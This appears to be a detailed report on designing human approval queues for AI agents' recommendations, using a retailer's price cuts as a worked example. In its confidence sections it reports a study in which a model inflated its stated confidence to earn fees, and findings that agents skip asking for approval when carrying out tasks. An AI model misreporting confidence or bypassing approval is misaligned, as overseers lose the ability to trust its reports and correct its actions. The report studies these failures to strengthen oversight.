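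On the other hand, these agents can make mistakes that a conventional forecasting program would not, such as misreading a contract or inventing a competitor's price. Reviewers may therefore have more outright errors to catch than Zalando's managers did. That would make review more valuable if they noticed the errors, but they are less likely to do so if they know only what the agent has told them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may err together when both rely on the same sources. A retail reviewer who reads only the agent's summary runs this risk, which a recent visit to the shop would reduce.

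### Purposes other than profit

One objection to all these studies is that companies do not use human review only to raise profit. They may also want it to prevent unlawful or unfair decisions, protect customers, handle events that no forecast covers, or have someone who can explain a decision. Zalando kept people involved in its newer system partly for financial accountability and partly so that they could intervene in a crisis such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Results from two weeks of ordinary trading provide little evidence of how valuable it is to be able to intervene in a crisis.

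An experiment shows how profit can be the wrong measure. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 people ran competing firms in pairs. The firm with the lower price won all 60 simulated customers, who would pay at most 4. Some people could use an algorithm that had learned to keep prices at that maximum and to answer any undercutting with a price of 1. On average, 82% chose to use it when they could override its prices, compared with 53% when they had to hand over control completely. But people who could override the algorithm often undercut its high price. In the last of five games, the average market price was 3.1 without the algorithm, 2.7 with full delegation and 2.2 with overrides. The overrides cost the firms money, but customers paid less, and the firms came closer to competing as the law expects.

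The objection also changes what a company should compare. If it must keep a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons, it should compare people with AI to people without it, and people with AI usually do better. If it can choose to use AI alone, it can treat the cost of overrides as an insurance premium. In the example with 64 rejections, unlimited overrides cost the garden-chair retailer 4,000 euros a week, or 208,000 euros a year. That is worth paying if the reviewers prevent greater harm not included in the weekly figures, such as a large fine or an injury to a customer.

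However, the power to overrule protects against rare disasters only if reviewers notice them, and the low catch rates in software review give reason to doubt that they will. The need for protection also doesn't justify every kind of override. A reviewer who can stop an unlawful price does not also need the power to change a lawful one from 48 euros to 46 on a hunch. Companies can measure the profit from these two powers separately, and accept a loss only on the power to stop unlawful prices, because it protects people.

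## Which recommendations should go to a person?

Reviewing a recommendation pays when it prevents more loss than it causes. Suppose a proposal has a probability p of being faulty. A faulty proposal loses L if it takes effect, and reviewers stop it with probability d, the catch rate, so review prevents an average loss of p × L × d. Each review costs c in working time. Reviewers also reject a share f of the sound proposals, and each of these rejections forgoes a gain of G. Review is therefore worth its cost when

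p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × G

At the garden-chair retailer, 4% of proposed price cuts are faulty (p). A faulty cut loses 5,000 euros (L), a sound one gains 400 euros (G), and each review takes 5 euros of working time (c). If reviewers catch half of the faulty cuts and reject 5% of the sound ones, review prevents an average loss of 100 euros per proposal and costs 5 + 0.96 × 0.05 × 400 = 24.20 euros, so it is worthwhile. For small cuts on familiar products, only 0.5% are faulty and each faulty cut loses 500 euros. At the same catch rate, review prevents an average loss of 1.25 euros per proposal, less than the 5 euros of working time.

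Whether review is worthwhile depends on the reviewers as well as the risk. With the first set of figures, review is no longer worthwhile if the catch rate falls below about 12%, and some measured catch rates are only slightly higher than that.

The rule compares review with letting a proposal through, but the software could also refuse it automatically. With these reviewers and a loss of 5,000 euros per fault, the retailer does best to let a type of proposal through if fewer than 1% are faulty, and to review it if between 1% and 13% are. Above 13%, the faulty cuts that reviewers miss cost more than the sound cuts they approve bring in, so the software should refuse that type.

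### Size, reversibility and novelty

Nobody knows p and L for a single proposal, so companies sort proposals into tiers by features that software can check. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and accepts that continuous oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would also refer actions to a person when they are new, when they affect outsiders or when the agent has little confidence in them.

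Size and reversibility affect L. A large price cut loses more per sale, and a mistake keeps losing money until somebody notices and undoes it. The retailer can restore the chair's old price within an hour, but it cannot take back 60 chairs sold to a clearance dealer. Novelty affects p. The retailer can estimate how often cuts on garden furniture go wrong from hundreds of past cases, but it has no such record for its first electric bicycle. People may also catch more faults in new cases, because they are more likely to know something the software does not, as the car-parts buyers did.

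The retailer's tiers might look like this, with further cases going to a person because the law demands it.

| Proposal | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Cut of up to 10% on a product with a long sales record | Takes effect at once, except for a small random sample that goes to a reviewer |
| Larger cut, or any cut on a new product | One reviewer |
| Sale of remaining stock to a dealer | One reviewer and the process owner |
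| Price below a fixed floor | Software refuses it |

Suppose 400 of the 600 weekly proposals are small cuts, and only two of these are faulty, each of which would lose 500 euros. The other 200 proposals contain 22 faulty cuts, which would lose 119,000 euros in total. If the reviewers check everything, with the same catch and false rejection rates as before, review adds 45,480 euros a week. If they check only the 200, it adds 54,940 euros and takes 17 hours instead of 50. The random sample would reduce this gain slightly. The reviewers could spend some of the time saved checking the larger cuts more carefully.

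The software should apply these rules, because an agent may fail to ask for approval when it should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on scenarios such as deleting files or sending messages. Every model asked the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models were also tested with a written policy that settled the right answer, and they followed it almost perfectly. An instruction such as "ask before any cut above 10%" is therefore safer than "ask if a cut seems risky", and a check outside the agent is safer still.

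### Limits on the total

A limit on each decision does little if the agent can make many decisions. If price cuts of up to 10% need no review, an agent that lowers the chair's price by 9% three weeks in a row takes it from 60 euros to 45.21, a cut of almost 25% that no person has seen. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into agent software, gives the example of a rule that a manager must approve every purchase order of 50,000 euros or more. The rule applies to each order separately, so two orders of 30,000 euros for the same parts would both go through without approval. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the rule, for example if it orders every week instead of every month.

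Small errors also add up across products. If a shared error costs 100 euros on each of 400 small cuts, the retailer loses 40,000 euros in a week, although no single cut seemed worth a review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends nested limits, including budget caps, partly because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists accumulating cost as a reason for the software to call in a person.

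The retailer could limit how far a product's price may fall within four weeks, and how much revenue all unreviewed cuts together may lose in a week. When the agent reaches the weekly limit, pausing it while the process owner examines the whole batch makes more sense than sending the next 200 small cuts to the reviewers, which would overwhelm them. An error of 100 euros in each proposal is hard to see when the proposals are reviewed one at a time, but obvious in the total.

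### How a system learns when to defer

Fixed tiers treat all small cuts alike, even if the agent is much better at pricing chairs than lamps. A method called learning to defer uses past cases to decide who should handle each new one. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, describe the standard version. For each past case, the program needs the right answer, the AI's answer and the person's answer. It then learns a number g between 0 and 1 for each kind of case, the probability that the AI decides, so as to minimise

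g × (AI's error rate) + (1 − g) × (person's error rate)

The program therefore sends a case to a person if the person is more likely than the AI agent to be right. The agent being unsure is not enough reason, because the reviewer may be unsure too. For example, both may be very unsure whether a price cut will be profitable if that depends on next month's weather.

The retailer would struggle to get suitable data. Its reviewers see the agent's price before they decide, so their decisions do not show what they would have chosen alone. A simpler method uses only the agent's confidence, meaning its estimate of the probability that it is right. According to DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, an agent should ask a person when its confidence is below

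1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%. For the retailer's price cuts, it is 1 − 5 ÷ 5,000 = 99.9%. This formula assumes the reviewer is always right. If reviewers catch half of the faulty cuts and reject 5% of the sound ones, the threshold falls to about 99.0%.

A system that learns from its reviewers' corrections can also stop learning too early. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that learns whether an answer was right only by sending it to an expert. If the system overestimates its accuracy on one kind of answer, it stops sending that kind and gets no evidence to correct the estimate. Suppose the retailer's first 20 reviewed cuts on lamps are all sound. Even if 10% of lamp cuts were faulty, 20 in a row would be sound 12% of the time, so it is too soon to stop reviewing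 them. The paper's proposed algorithm uses an accuracy estimate close to the lowest that fits the evidence so far, and keeps sending answers to the expert until the evidence supports a higher one.

The retailer is in a slightly better position because it still gets sales figures for unreviewed cuts after a month. Reviewing a random sample of small cuts gives it evidence sooner, if the reviewers examine the sample carefully.

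### When the agent's confidence is wrong

Confidence is calibrated if 90% of the proposals with a stated confidence of 90% turn out to be right. If the retailer's threshold is 99% and the agent states 99.5% confidence for cuts of which 4% are faulty, those cuts all skip a review that would have been worth 100 − 24.20 = 75.80 euros each. If the agent's stated confidence is too low, the queue fills with proposals that need no review.

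*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibration alone is not enough. To help people choose which proposals to review, an agent must also give sound proposals higher confidence than faulty ones. An agent that stated 96% confidence for every price cut would be perfectly calibrated at the retailer, but reviewers could not use that figure to decide which cuts to check.

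*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found problems with both on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent wrote a solution, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Solutions that were correct | Correct solution ranked above an incorrect one |
|---|---|---|---|
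| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. Telling the second agent to search for bugs made it less overconfident, but with GPT, its estimates fell by about the same amount for correct and incorrect solutions, so they did not distinguish the two any better. A statistical correction based on known results almost eliminated GPT's overconfidence, but this kind of correction doesn't change how the solutions rank. Newer models solve more of these tasks, so the gap between estimates and results may have narrowed.

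The evidence on using agents' own estimates to rank cases is mixed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was too high to serve as a probability but useful for ranking cases. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), which studied work closer to a business recommendation, found weaker support. An agent read a finished data analysis and estimated how often a repeat with slightly different choices would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its estimates and how often this actually happened was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they did not. Running the analysis several times is therefore a better test of its stability than asking the agent.

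A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be close on average but far off for some kinds of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, including loan approvals and hotel bookings. On average, GPT-5-mini behaved as though it were right 80% of the time, and it was right 78% of the time. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some online comments. The retailer should therefore check calibration separately for each product group.

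The models also acted without a person at different levels of confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimate the threshold at 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. If a company lets the agent decide when to ask a person, changing the model could suddenly multiply the recommendations sent for approval or reduce them to none. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as asking, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices between acting and asking from 64.7% to 87.1%.

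Incentives can also distort the confidence an agent reports. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told a language model its true chance of success on each task and let it choose what to report to a user, who decided whether to delegate. The model earned a fee for delegated tasks, and it reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks. An agent that gains from skipping review should not supply the confidence estimate used to decide whether review is needed. The retailer can calculate that estimate from its records of past cuts.

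### How many proposals two reviewers can handle

Each of the retailer's two reviewers has 30 hours a week for reviews. At five minutes per review, they can handle 720 proposals a week between them, or 24 an hour. A simple queueing model treats them as one fast reviewer and assumes that proposals arrive at random and that reviews vary in length. The mean time between a proposal's arrival and the decision is then

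1 ÷ (reviews possible per hour − proposals arriving per hour)

At 600 proposals a week, 20 arrive per working hour and the reviewers can handle 24, so the mean time from arrival to decision is 1 ÷ (24 − 20) hours, or 15 minutes. At 700 a week, a sixth more, it is 1.5 hours, six times as long. At 750, the backlog grows by 30 proposals a week. *SARC* uses a formula that counts the reviewers separately, which gives about 16 minutes at 600 proposals a week and also 1.5 hours at 700.

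A real queue can be slower, because proposals may arrive together. If the agent works overnight and delivers 120 proposals every morning, the reviewers need five hours to clear them, and the average proposal waits about two and a half hours.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in high-risk fields, applies Little's law, under which the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which people clear it. After ten weeks at 750 proposals a week, the retailer has a backlog of 300. Reviewers clear 24 proposals an hour, so a new one waits 300 ÷ 24 = 12.5 working hours, or just over two days.

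When reviewers are close to capacity, each review takes up their time and delays every proposal behind it. In the model that Saketos and colleagues use, the system accounts for this delay when deciding whether to ask an expert, and sends fewer cases as the backlog grows. In their tests on mathematical and medical questions, this adjustment became essential once experts could not keep up. However, the model assumes that experts are always right, and it would reduce review in the busiest weeks. A busy week may be one in which a data error has produced hundreds of bad proposals, so the retailer should apply such a rule only to its safer tiers.

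### Why stale recommendations are dangerous

The longer a proposal waits for approval, the more likely it is that the facts behind it have changed. A reviewer can easily miss this in a proposed price cut, for example, because the old stock count, the sales forecast and the new price are still consistent with each other. If the agent counted the stock on Monday and the reviewer approves the cut on Wednesday, the decision looks current even though the analysis is two days old.

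The software should compare the proposal with current records when the reviewer opens it and again before the price changes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar check of an agent's authority at the moment of each sensitive action, particularly after a delay.

*SARC* requires the software to refuse an action if nobody answers in time. In its purchase-order example, the manager has ten minutes. *SARC* also argues that if the usual wait for an answer is longer than the time the company has to undo the action, the company has to add reviewers, change the rule or block that kind of action.

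Automatic refusal suits a purchase order that nobody can cancel, but it is expensive for ordinary price cuts. A fresh cut that takes effect without review still gains the retailer 184 euros on average, because 96% of such cuts gain 400 euros and the 4% that are faulty lose 5,000. The retailer would lose money on average only if more than 7.4% of cuts were faulty. A long wait could raise the share above that level, so the retailer might let small, fresh cuts through when reviewers are busy but should refuse old ones.

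### When more review lets more faults through

Sending a reviewer more cases may also make each review worse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan simulated this with 125 actions by programming agents. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer stopped a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

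With a capacity (C) of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and catches 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Capacity | Dangerous actions that pass if everything goes to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that pass at the best setting | Share of actions reviewed at the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
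| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

At the best setting, the software lets some dangerous actions through without review, but the reviewer catches enough of the other dangerous actions to offset those misses.

Turan simulated the reviewer and assumed that the reviewer gets steadily worse with fatigue, so it is unsurprising that too much review does harm. The percentages would not apply to the retailer, because two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous and the reviewer never rested. Zhang and colleagues assume a different curve, in which people improve briefly as they warm up, then tire, and recover overnight. Their program takes this curve into account when it chooses between person and AI. In tests that also used simulated reviewers, it was more accurate than programs that ignore fatigue.

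Some evidence comes from outside these simulations. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which sending people selected cases improved the detection of real problems by about 15% compared with blanket oversight. Neither result shows how many price cuts a person can review well in a day. The retailer would have to measure this, and could then set a daily maximum for each reviewer. When the agent proposes more price cuts than the reviewers' maximum, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slowing the work down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers.

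### Why people disagree about what is risky

Routing rules and learning programs both need someone to say which past cases deserved a review, and people often disagree about this. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as kappa and alpha, which are 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the 125 actions as each of them. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Some of this disagreement came from the instructions, which gave the three reviewers different attitudes to risk.

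Human raters have produced similar or worse results when the question was open. Pochampally asked three computer-science students whether an agent should act at once in each of 156 scenarios, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.54. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three people to mark where somebody should have interrupted a programming agent's 56-step run. They marked 8, 6 and 15 steps, and there was no step that all three marked. Their alpha was 0.05, although this comes from a single run.

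People agree much more when they have specific criteria to apply. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people used criteria written for each case to judge whether agents had behaved unsafely, and they agreed on 210 of 216 runs. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts followed a written protocol and reached a kappa of about 0.75 on outputs from agents that operate phones. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports that people gave the same risk score to agents' actions 91.5% of the time, but this figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which would be high if most of the actions were harmless.

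The retailer's reviewers will agree more often on a factual question, such as "Is the new price below what we paid?", than on a judgment, such as "Is this cut risky?" Written criteria move the decision about how much risk is acceptable from the reviewers to the process owner, who has to choose the limits. A program trained on one reviewer's labels copies that reviewer's tolerance for risk.

For price cuts, the retailer can partly avoid the problem by measuring losses instead of relying on opinions. If a randomised holdout shows that unreviewed cuts of 10% to 15% make money on average, the process owner has good reason to raise the limit, even if a cautious reviewer would have called many of those cuts risky. For a rare decision such as closing a factory, managers still have to argue about the risk before they decide.

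## How should the queue be designed and tested?

Routing determines which proposals reach a person. The screen, the staffing and the checks before and after the review then affect how many faults that person stops. Experiments, mostly from medicine, airport security and data entry, support some of these design choices, while others are based only on advice.

### Equal effort to approve and to reject

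According to the University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, software steers people towards approval if approving takes one click and rejecting takes several steps or a written justification. This is advice, but *Bias in the Loop* tested something similar by having 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type corrections missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

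Making rejection harder reduces false rejections but lets more faults through. At the garden-chair retailer, a missed fault costs 5,000 euros and a false rejection costs 400, so making rejection harder saves money only if it prevents more than 12.5 false rejections for each additional missed fault. Until the retailer has measured this ratio, it is safer to let reviewers approve or reject with one click.

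The queue should not preselect either answer. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote with an AI that placed suggestions directly in their text, and some treated the suggestions as the default and did not feel they had chosen to include them. A preselected "approve" might have the same effect, although the study was about writing. Leaving both answers unselected adds one click per proposal.

Requiring a reason makes the reviewer stop and think, and it helps the company learn which overrides make money. But if only rejections need a reason, a busy reviewer can avoid the work by approving. The retailer could require reasons for both approvals and rejections, but only for larger cuts and new products. At a minute each, reasons for 200 such proposals would take a little over three hours a week, compared with ten hours for all 600. This recommendation isn't based on an experiment, and reviewers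 may just paste in the same sentence every time.

The screen should also show when a proposal expires and what will happen then. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends pausing the agent if nobody answers and using a coloured signal to show how easily the company could undo the action. It does not report testing either idea.

### Single proposals, batches and groups

With batch approval, a reviewer could approve 200 small cuts in a few minutes, but could easily miss one with a misplaced decimal point. However, a reviewer who sees proposals only one at a time can miss their combined effect.

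The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues offers some evidence on grouping. Two thirds of its forbidden actions broke a rule only in combination with the agent's earlier steps. People who saw those steps in a chronological log approved 29 of 80 such actions. People who saw the same facts with a sentence connecting the relevant steps to the pending action approved 22 of 80, a difference that may be due to chance. The second group also decided about five seconds faster across all the actions. When the fault depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions, so a single sentence may be too little for complicated cases.

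A retailer could show 20 proposed price cuts on garden furniture on one screen, with their combined effect on sales and stock, and let the reviewer decide on each one separately. The screen should list unusual cuts first. A button that approves all 20 makes sense only if the cuts are small and rely on the same data. Grouping also delays the first proposals, which have to wait until the group is complete.

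### Workload, breaks and rotation

The largest study of real work gives little support to the fixed limits that many safety rules set on how long a person may inspect things without a break. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The experts' cancer detection rate did not change over the 200 women they examined after a break. They became faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24% because they raised fewer false alarms. The paper cites a similar result from airport security, where screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and could take breaks when they wished found as many planted threats as colleagues limited to 20 minutes.

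Anthropic's testers got worse during a session, but they were guarding an artificial project, while the mammogram experts worked at their own pace and knew that a missed cancer could kill. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* also describes the research on breaks as contradictory, possibly because jobs differ so much. The retailer should let its reviewers choose their breaks, and compare their catch rates early and late in the day to see whether its daily maximum is low enough.

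Rotation is meant to prevent slower changes, such as reviewers losing pricing skills or becoming too used to one agent. Reviewers could swap product groups every few months, or set some prices each week without seeing the agent's proposal. Swapping leaves reviewers less familiar with the products, and setting prices unaided takes working time. Both options are supported by reasoning rather than tests. A better interface cannot replace such changes to the job. Faas, Langer and Baum (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. They note that oversight often makes for poor work and that interface design can support only some aspects of it.

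### The knowledge and authority to refuse

A reviewer needs several powers besides rejection. The University of Kent article lists pausing the process, asking for more information, referring the case to a colleague and reversing a completed action. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that nobody will stop a process if they expect to be penalized for it. The analyst Fern Halper adds that junior staff may never learn enough to judge difficult cases if agents take over the work that used to teach them. These are practitioners' opinions, but they are plausible.

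A daily target can indirectly penalize reviewers for investigating. If the retailer expects 60 decisions a day, a reviewer who spends half an hour investigating a suspicious stock count falls six proposals behind. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The retailer should therefore exclude time spent on investigations from any daily target and accept fewer decisions per reviewer.

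### Does a second reviewer help?

If two reviewers each stop half of the faulty proposals and work independently, together they stop 75% (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). But each may put in less effort because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets. Pairs who could not see each other's results found 70.9%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people. The pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 in 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

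In another experiment, the second inspector saw marks that a very reliable colleague had supposedly made. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9. When the marks stopped appearing in the last quarter of the session, the pairs still found 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for people working alone. These inspectors had only one task, but in earlier experiments that Cymek describes, second inspectors with several tasks at once checked much less if they could see a reliable colleague's results.

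The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 doses, but only 36 of these (1%) received an independent one. In nearly all the other cases, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check. Required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, and each check took 6.4 minutes. Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked voluntarily, perhaps because they chose cases in which a check was useful. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and Li, 2019) found only three high-quality studies, one of which showed an improvement.

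A second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first one's answer. Suppose both of the retailer's reviewers check the 200 larger or less familiar cuts each week, and either can reject a cut. The first reviewer misses 11 of the 22 faulty cuts, which would lose 59,500 euros. If the second stops half of those and rejects 5% of the sound cuts that the first approved, the second review adds:

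29,750 − 3,382 − 1,000 = 25,368 euros

The last two figures are the gains lost through false rejections and the cost of working time. If the second reviewer relies on the first and stops only 10% of the remaining faults, the benefit falls to about 1,600 euros. Even an independent second reviewer may stop fewer than 50%, because faults that one person misses tend to be hard for another to spot.

### An automated check before the person

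Ordinary software can reject a proposal with a missing field, an old stock count, a price in the wrong currency or a sum that doesn't add up. These checks cost little to run and don't become less accurate over a long queue. Checking whether the agent's argument makes sense requires another language model, which is less dependable.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A checker might similarly miss a hotel's reservation of 50 chairs if the agent left it out of the proposal. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the study does not show how much unnecessary work the systems would create.

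The retailer's checker should also receive the warehouse and sales records themselves, along with an explicit instruction to compare them with the proposal. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model missed an error when it saw only the answer, but flagged it when it also saw the source passages. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on papers with 145 planted errors. The models found few of the errors, but adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found.

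A checker built on the agent's own model may approve an error because it would have made the same one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) explains that models from one family tend to share training data and gaps in knowledge. Using another company's model only partly solves this. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the more accurate models had more similar errors.

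Adding more checkers therefore helps less than their number suggests. If k checkers have errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found a correlation of 0.21 among ten models, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They recommend using a small set of cases with known answers to find the errors that models share.

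A good automated check also reduces the value of reviewing the remaining proposals. Suppose it stops 18 of the retailer's 24 faulty cuts and no sound ones. Reviewers then receive 582 proposals, of which only six, or 1%, are faulty. If they catch half of the faulty ones, each review prevents an average loss of about 26 euros and costs about 25 euros. If reviewers become less attentive because faults are so rare, reviewing loses money.

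People may also need to review cases that the software does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews in the main US food assistance programme. If the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target when staff checked only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when staff also carried out ordinary reviews. For the retailer, reviewing a random sample of the proposals that pass the check would serve the same purpose.

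### Testing with planted errors

Airports routinely test their screeners with planted errors. Software inserts X-ray pictures of weapons into images of passengers' bags, records whether the screener reacts, then reveals the test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these threats. But screeners who examined a sample of the test images judged that 34% of them had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Planted errors that look artificial can make reviewers seem better than they are. In an undercover test cited by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, airport screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives.

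Planted errors can also improve detection, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets, with hardly any more false alarms. A later experiment used two kinds of target, and the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted ones. If the retailer plants only misplaced decimal points, its reviewers will probably not get better at noticing exaggerated sales forecasts.

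The retailer should therefore plant several kinds of fault and report the catch rate for each. In *Bias in the Loop*, people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those they had to understand the rules to spot. Larger errors were also caught more often in *EduPanel* (2026), where experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

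Suppose the retailer plants ten faulty cuts a week for five weeks and its reviewers catch 30 of the 50. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. With 200 planted cuts and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. The overall rate can also hide a serious weakness in catching one type of fault. Suppose 25 of the 50 faults were misplaced decimal points and 25 were exaggerated forecasts, and reviewers caught 23 of the decimal errors but only seven of the forecasts. The catch rates would be 92% (95% interval 75% to 98%) and 28% (14% to 48%). These intervals are wide, but they do not overlap.

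A planted price cut must not change a real price, even if a reviewer approves it. The safest design is for the pricing system to refuse every proposal on a list of planted cuts that neither the agent nor the reviewers can access. The software should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer answers, before they warn colleagues or call a supplier. It should also exclude planted cuts from sales forecasts and from the data the agent learns from. A company can also test reviewers away from the live system. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff looked for errors in a simulated setting, where no patient could receive the wrong drug. They identified or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards, but people who know they are in a simulation may be more careful than usual.

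Reviewers should know that the company plants errors and how it will use the results, but not which proposals are tests. Planting a fault that nobody could detect from the screen and the available records would be unfair. So would ranking two people by 25 planted cuts each, because chance could easily explain a gap of 15 percentage points in their catch rates. Under European airport rules, screeners with low scores get further training and must pass a test before they resume work, which is a better model than punishment. Bonuses may not help, since a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants in *Bias in the Loop* had no meaningful effect. If the company judges reviewers by their catch rate, it has to count false rejections too.

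### Checks after approval

Planted errors cover only the faults that somebody thought of. To find others, a colleague who doesn't know who approved a cut can examine a random sample of approved cuts more thoroughly. If reviewers catch half of the faulty cuts and reject 5% of the sound ones, they approve 559 cuts a week, of which 12 are faulty. A weekly sample of 30 would then contain about two faulty cuts every three weeks. Spending half an hour on each cut would take 15 hours a week, which is a lot of time for measuring the fault rate, but the sample is useful for discovering new kinds of fault. The colleague should also examine some rejected cuts, because otherwise nobody will notice when reviewers reject sound ones.

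Comparing predicted with actual sales can expose errors that no reader would see in the proposal. But these results arrive only after the agent has made about 2,400 more proposals. An alert when a product's daily sales leave the predicted range would give an earlier warning, though it would also cause some false alarms in unusual weather.

If a check finds a bad decision, the company needs a way to undo it. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from errors, includes useful criteria for judging a repair. The wrong values should be correct again, the agent should have explained the error and got the user's agreement before fixing it, its account should match the records, and it should not have changed anything else without permission. Restoring the garden chair's price to 60 euros is not enough if an advertisement still shows 48. The retailer should rehearse the rollback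 on a test product and have a person approve any repair the agent proposes, since the repair may be faulty too.

The process owner can follow the queue with five measures, each of which can look good for the wrong reason.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Planted faults may be easier to see than real ones, and an average can hide a kind of fault that reviewers almost never catch |
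| Time per item | An open screen does not prove that anyone is reading; in *Bias in the Loop*, right and wrong answers took the same average time |
| Queue age | It falls when reviewers approve without reading or when old proposals expire, and a low average can hide a few very old proposals |
| False rejections | A reviewer who approves everything has none, and the company may never learn what a rejected proposal would have earned |
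| Reversals | A low number may mean that nobody checks approved decisions, and a high number may mean that the later checks work well |

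## Is the person who approved a recommendation to blame for it?

Even a well-run approval queue lets some faulty recommendations through. Each one carries the name of the person who approved it, but it is harder to decide whether that person deserves blame.

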